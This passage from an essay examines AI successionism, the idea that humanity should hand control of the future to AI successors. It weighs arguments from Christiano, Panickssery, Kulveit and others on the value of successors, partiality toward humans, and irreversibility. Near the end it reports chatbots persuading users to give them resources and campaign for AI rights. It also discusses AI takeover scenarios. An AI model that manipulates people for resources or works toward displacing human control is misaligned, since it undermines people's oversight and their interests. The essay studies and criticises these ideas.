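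In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame that humanity carries like a torch. He asked, if AI could carry the flame much further and produce bliss and kinds of value we can't imagine, shouldn't we let it? He calls what is ultimately valuable "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes this to mean something like the spark of life. A more sympathetic reader takes it to mean life becoming more complex in a way that respects individual people.

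Conscious lives differ enormously in what they contain, so complexity of value is a good reason not to make consciousness the whole standard. Hedonium would meet that standard as well as anything else. Requiring potentia might exclude hedonium, but the two readings of the term are so different that we can't tell from the word alone what else it would exclude. Still, a standard with too few requirements can be fixed by adding more. The AIs in the voluntary handover already meet the fullest standard available, so Faggella could accept this criticism and keep his conclusion.

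Samuel answers in Vox that value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. That is a decent reason not to apologize for wanting to exist. But the successors would be valuable to each other too, so it doesn't follow that their universe would be worse than ours.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more exact test in 2018. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a future under a good successor must be worth at least that much. Pressman's successors, at 0.7, would fail this test.

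Like Soares in the parable of the ant queen, Christiano separates an AI's capacity for experience from what it wants, and he thinks what it wants matters much more for the long-run future. The astronomer Martin Rees seems to rely on the AI's experience instead, if the title of The Trajectory's *If they're conscious, we should step aside* summarizes his view fairly. Rees thinks humanity is a stepping stone, and that losing our species would be less tragic than wasting the chance to seed a much more diverse future. But a conscious AI might have no interest in diversity, and although we would owe such an AI decent treatment, we would not owe it control of the long-run future.

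Many people trust AIs with the future because they think of them as children, but Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to think of them as corporations. He imagines an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and maximizes profit, or some distorted version of it. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which quotes him, suggests that many effective altruists expect little value from unaligned AI because they picture a paperclip maximizer. Christiano's comparison doesn't depend on that picture, because humans founded and run PepsiCo, and it still pursues a goal that few people would want to see maximized across a galaxy.

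Yet Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would pass his test. In his example, a civilization simulates evolution on a computer until an intelligent species appears, and then gives that species control of the real world. If every civilization did this, they would in effect swap worlds, which he thinks is much better than each accepting a 10% risk of extinction. A selfish civilization could cheat by accepting a new world while keeping its old one, so he would first test whether the simulated species would hand over its own world in turn. He doubts that it would matter morally if the species' planet were 10% smaller than ours.

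One reader replied that if Christiano trusts these aliens because he expects them to want roughly what he wants, then they are aligned with him after all. That seems right in the ordinary sense of "aligned", though not in his narrower sense, because they aren't trying to do what he wants. In both senses the standard comes from humans, but beings with no human ancestors can meet it.

Christiano guessed in 2018 that unaligned successors would recover about 25% of the value that people would otherwise lose by failing to align AI. He said more thought might move that number to 0% or above 90%. He regards a handover as a backup plan, because people who keep control can still hand it over later.

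### The forest and the better forest

In 2026, a critic of successionism distinguished two roles that humans could give up. In *control successionism*, AIs steer the future instead of humans. In *experiential successionism*, AIs replace humans and animals as the beings whose experiences give the universe its moral worth. Either can happen without the other. In the Culture novels, the Minds largely run society, but people still enjoy their lives. A few humans might also govern a galaxy in which nearly all the experience belonged to digital minds. In the voluntary handover, humans give up both roles, though they could remain specifiers long after they were gone if the AIs kept judging futures by human standards.

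In the critic's story, a woman walking in a forest meets a "Forest Successionist" who offers to replace the forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever she likes about it. She says she likes real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. He replies that advanced plastic plants could do all of that better, and accuses her of depriving future generations. The critic thinks this is absurd, and that it would be worse with love or happiness, because nobody can define those so exactly that nothing would be lost if an AI increased the defined properties and let everything else shrink.

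One reader agreed that plastic would be worse but argued that forests can be improved. Loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the US West Coast, and less than 1% of the original forest remains on the East Coast, so the forest in the story has probably already lost a good deal. The reader described a better forest, where the trees are as tall as redwoods and grow handholds for climbing. Walkways connect them, and some bear peaches or walnuts. The forest has fireflies and glowing mushrooms but no ticks, and its bears never attack anyone. He would happily see it replace many ordinary forests, but not all, because he values variety.

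This is a good reply. Complexity of value gives the walker a reason to refuse the plastic plants but not the better forest, which may have everything she could list and more. She could still say that she loves *this* forest, as Cohen's conservatism would allow, but then she is no longer objecting that the replacement lacks something.

The comparison also leaves out a point in the critic's favor, which is that after a handover no humans would be left to notice a mistake. People who replaced a forest could walk through the new one, notice that it lacked something, and perhaps replant the old one. Small doubts also multiply, as they did for Pressman's successors. If people care about 100 separate things and the successors have an independent 99% chance of having each, the chance that they have all 100 is only about 37%. If the missing one is something nobody had thought to write down, the successors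 might never know they lacked it. So the complexity of value makes a handover riskier, though it gives no reason to object to successors who have everything people care about.

### Goals that need no justification

The critic's other defense would work even if the successors were perfect. People may protect themselves and their place in the universe, and they may have goals without proving that those goals are objectively best. On this view, the humans in the earlier example don't have to be compared with designed lives at all, so they don't each need an extra weight of 190 to survive.

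The same reader asked what would stop everyone else from using this defense. If the founders of an AI company want to build a successor, they could ignore the critic's arguments and build one. An AI that wants every galaxy within reach could use the same defense. If everyone may pursue their own goals without justifying them, the strongest will control the future, and humans probably won't be the strongest for long.

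The critic could answer that having a goal doesn't entitle anyone to take what belongs to others. This reasonable limit would protect people who want to keep what they have, and it would forbid an AI to seize galaxies that humans had settled. But, as the reader pointed out, humans could lose their power without anyone violating their property rights. Suppose they own everything at first and sell 1% of their remaining property to AIs every year. They would have about 37% left after a century and less than 1% after five centuries, even if every sale was a good bargain for the seller.

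### Preferring one's own kind

The simplest objection to a handover is that some people want there to be humans. Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* makes this objection openly. She agrees with successionists that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. But she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't kill or sterilize her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she thinks successionists are wrong to ask her to ignore that preference.

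She would accept very gradual change if each generation came from the one before and endorsed it, which is roughly how chimpanzee-like ancestors became humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. This bothers her even though the llamas might be better company than we are. She might even accept a simulation in which her uploaded family and its descendants evolved at enormous speed, provided everyone in it really lived, because she values her children independently of any grandchildren they produce.

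Panickssery describes her preference as hardwired by biology. One reader objected that this doesn't make it worth keeping, since he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who vigorously oppose him and works hard to suppress it. Another reader distinguished urges that sabotage our other goals from preferences we can satisfy without interfering with those goals. The first replied that a preference for humans would conflict with his other goals if it left no room for sentient AIs, whose happiness he also values. He seems right that people need to endorse the preference and not merely have it. But many people who thought about it would probably endorse it, much as they endorse loving their own children.

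It is harder to say what this preference requires of people who don't share it. Panickssery says it would be odd to insist that other people prefer her family to their own. She expects most people to share her preference for the species, but some don't. One reader of the forest story said he felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of posthuman AIs. Asked whether he would flip a coin between having a baby and having a robot, he said he didn't plan to have children and would rather spend his time on other things, including robots. He doesn't seem to have misunderstood anything, and he differs from Panickssery because his *s* is zero and hers isn't.

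People could also become partial to AIs. The reader who described the better forest imagines someone in a few decades who knows a compassionate, poetic AI and would rather have it continue as her descendant than have children. One of Panickssery's readers said he wouldn't accept any successor until he had met it and felt the joy he feels watching a child play and learn. People already love adopted children and pets, so they could plausibly come to love AIs this way. If many did, partiality would become a reason for the handover.

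Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, give humanity a less personal kind of protection. They argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction. But they base this value on our being sentient, conscious and rational, and the AIs in the voluntary handover are all of these. Lavazza and Vilaça consider artificial successors mainly as insurance that could preserve and hand down human value if a disaster was about to end our species. Panickssery also thinks a worthy successor would be worth building if extinction was nearly inevitable. Such insurance gives no reason to stop having children, though it may tempt people to accept a disaster they could still prevent.

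### Why successionism spreads

Successionism is becoming more visible. In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took him to mean that AI should replace us.

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) tries to explain why such ideas spread. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could end badly for humanity, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad about becoming obsolete and anxious to be on the winning side. They have also learned from the past few centuries that technology generally makes life better. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of this discomfort, because it lets them see themselves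 as heroes on the right side of history and expect a wonderful future.

Kulveit thinks people built this story from ideas that were already popular. Some belittle humans as cruel or stupid apes. Others compare AIs to our children, or compare loyalty to humans with racism. AIs may also spread these ideas, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can get protection and resources from its users.

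None of this refutes successionism, and Kulveit doesn't claim that it does. He says he thinks successionist ideas are false and dangerous, but he sets their truth aside to study how they spread. One commenter thought it was bad form to psychoanalyze opponents before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Believing that you are among the few who see a catastrophe coming can be flattering too. The strength of Shiller's argument for replacement depends on its premises, regardless of who finds it comforting.

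An explanation like Kulveit's does affect how much we should trust other people's agreement. Suppose that 30% of AI engineers would accept successionism if it were true, and 25% would accept it even if it were false, because it made them feel better. If you first gave it a 50% chance of being true, learning that one of these engineers accepted it should raise your estimate only to about 55%. Applause at a symposium is weak evidence for the same reason.

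If people agreed to a handover because they found the successors charming, their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the successors were good. In 2018, Christiano worried that developers would make AIs that were very good at seeming sympathetic, and that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster. Kulveit notes that versions of GPT-4o, a chatbot released in 2024, had already persuaded some people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, without necessarily having made any progress in moral philosophy.

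People might also agree to a handover because they had given up. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a big AI lab who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to take permanent control of humanity. He said he would prefer a different outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and his greatest fear was that everyone would die. He is like a patient who agrees to an amputation because the doctor says she will otherwise die. Her consent is worth much less if the doctor is wrong. Many people who accepted a handover for this reason would presumably withdraw their consent if they learned that humanity could survive and stay in control.

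### A choice nobody can take back

We assumed that the successors in the voluntary handover had every quality on the list, but people facing a real handover would have to find out whether they did. *Should The Future Be Human?* notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them. This difference may not matter, but if it does, a lively and affectionate civilization of AIs might have no experiences at all. Kulveit argues that while we understand consciousness and value so poorly, replacing humanity could irreversibly destroy things we don't yet know about.

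He would rather first make humans much wiser, both individually and together, and he allows that such a humanity might choose some kind of handover. One reader thought he had conceded too much, and guessed that most people wouldn't want their descendants to dwindle to nothing even if humans had already become as intelligent as they could. That may well be true, but it is a reason to value the human line for its own sake, and greater wisdom would not remove it. Kulveit's point about irreversibility, by contrast, gets weaker as people learn more.

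How long people should wait before the handover depends on how safe waiting is. If the successors' civilization could last ten billion years, a thousand years of further thought would delay it by only a ten-millionth of that time. Waiting would then be worthwhile even for a tiny chance of discovering a fatal mistake. But suppose humanity faces a 0.01% risk of extinction each year from something other than AI that wouldn't threaten the successors. Over a thousand years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If waiting would reveal any fatal mistake in time to fix it, waiting is better only if the chance of such a mistake is above 9.5%.

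Another of Kulveit's readers used this kind of risk to argue for building powerful AI soon. If many technologies could destroy humanity, he thought, people will eventually find them, and an AI would be much better at surviving them. That is a serious argument for having a backup. But humans could build such AIs and keep living alongside them, so it doesn't show that humans should let AIs replace them.

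### People who say no

The objections to a handover have different sources. The objection that the successors might lack something people care about comes from complexity of value, and it disappears if they have everything people care about. Not knowing whether they do is a reason to delay an irreversible choice. It would be a reason even if human values were simple, because we could still be wrong about which machines are conscious. The wish for humans to go on existing comes from partiality. Nothing we could learn about the successors would remove this objection, because Panickssery already grants that they might be better than us.

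But partiality counts against a handover only if somebody has it. If everyone alive were content to be the last generation, a handover would not frustrate any living person's preferences. Kulveit suggests that extinction would still betray our ancestors, who struggled and made sacrifices so that we could be here. Many of them surely hoped for a long line of descendants, but they also hoped that their descendants would keep their religions, and few people think we are obliged to do so.

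In practice, some people would refuse. Suppose one person in a million wants to keep having children. That is 8,000 people, and if their numbers grew by 2% a year, there would be eight billion humans again in about 700 years. So if everyone is free to choose, and those who refuse keep enough resources to raise families, a handover might transfer most of the universe to AIs but would be very unlikely to end humanity.

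Their freedom would depend on what everyone else came to believe. One of Panickssery's readers thought most people might decide, on reflection, that having an unenhanced child was child abuse, because the child would probably have a much worse life than it was possible to give a child. A majority that believed this could stop the 8,000 from having children, with good intentions and without killing anyone, and the handover would no longer be voluntary.
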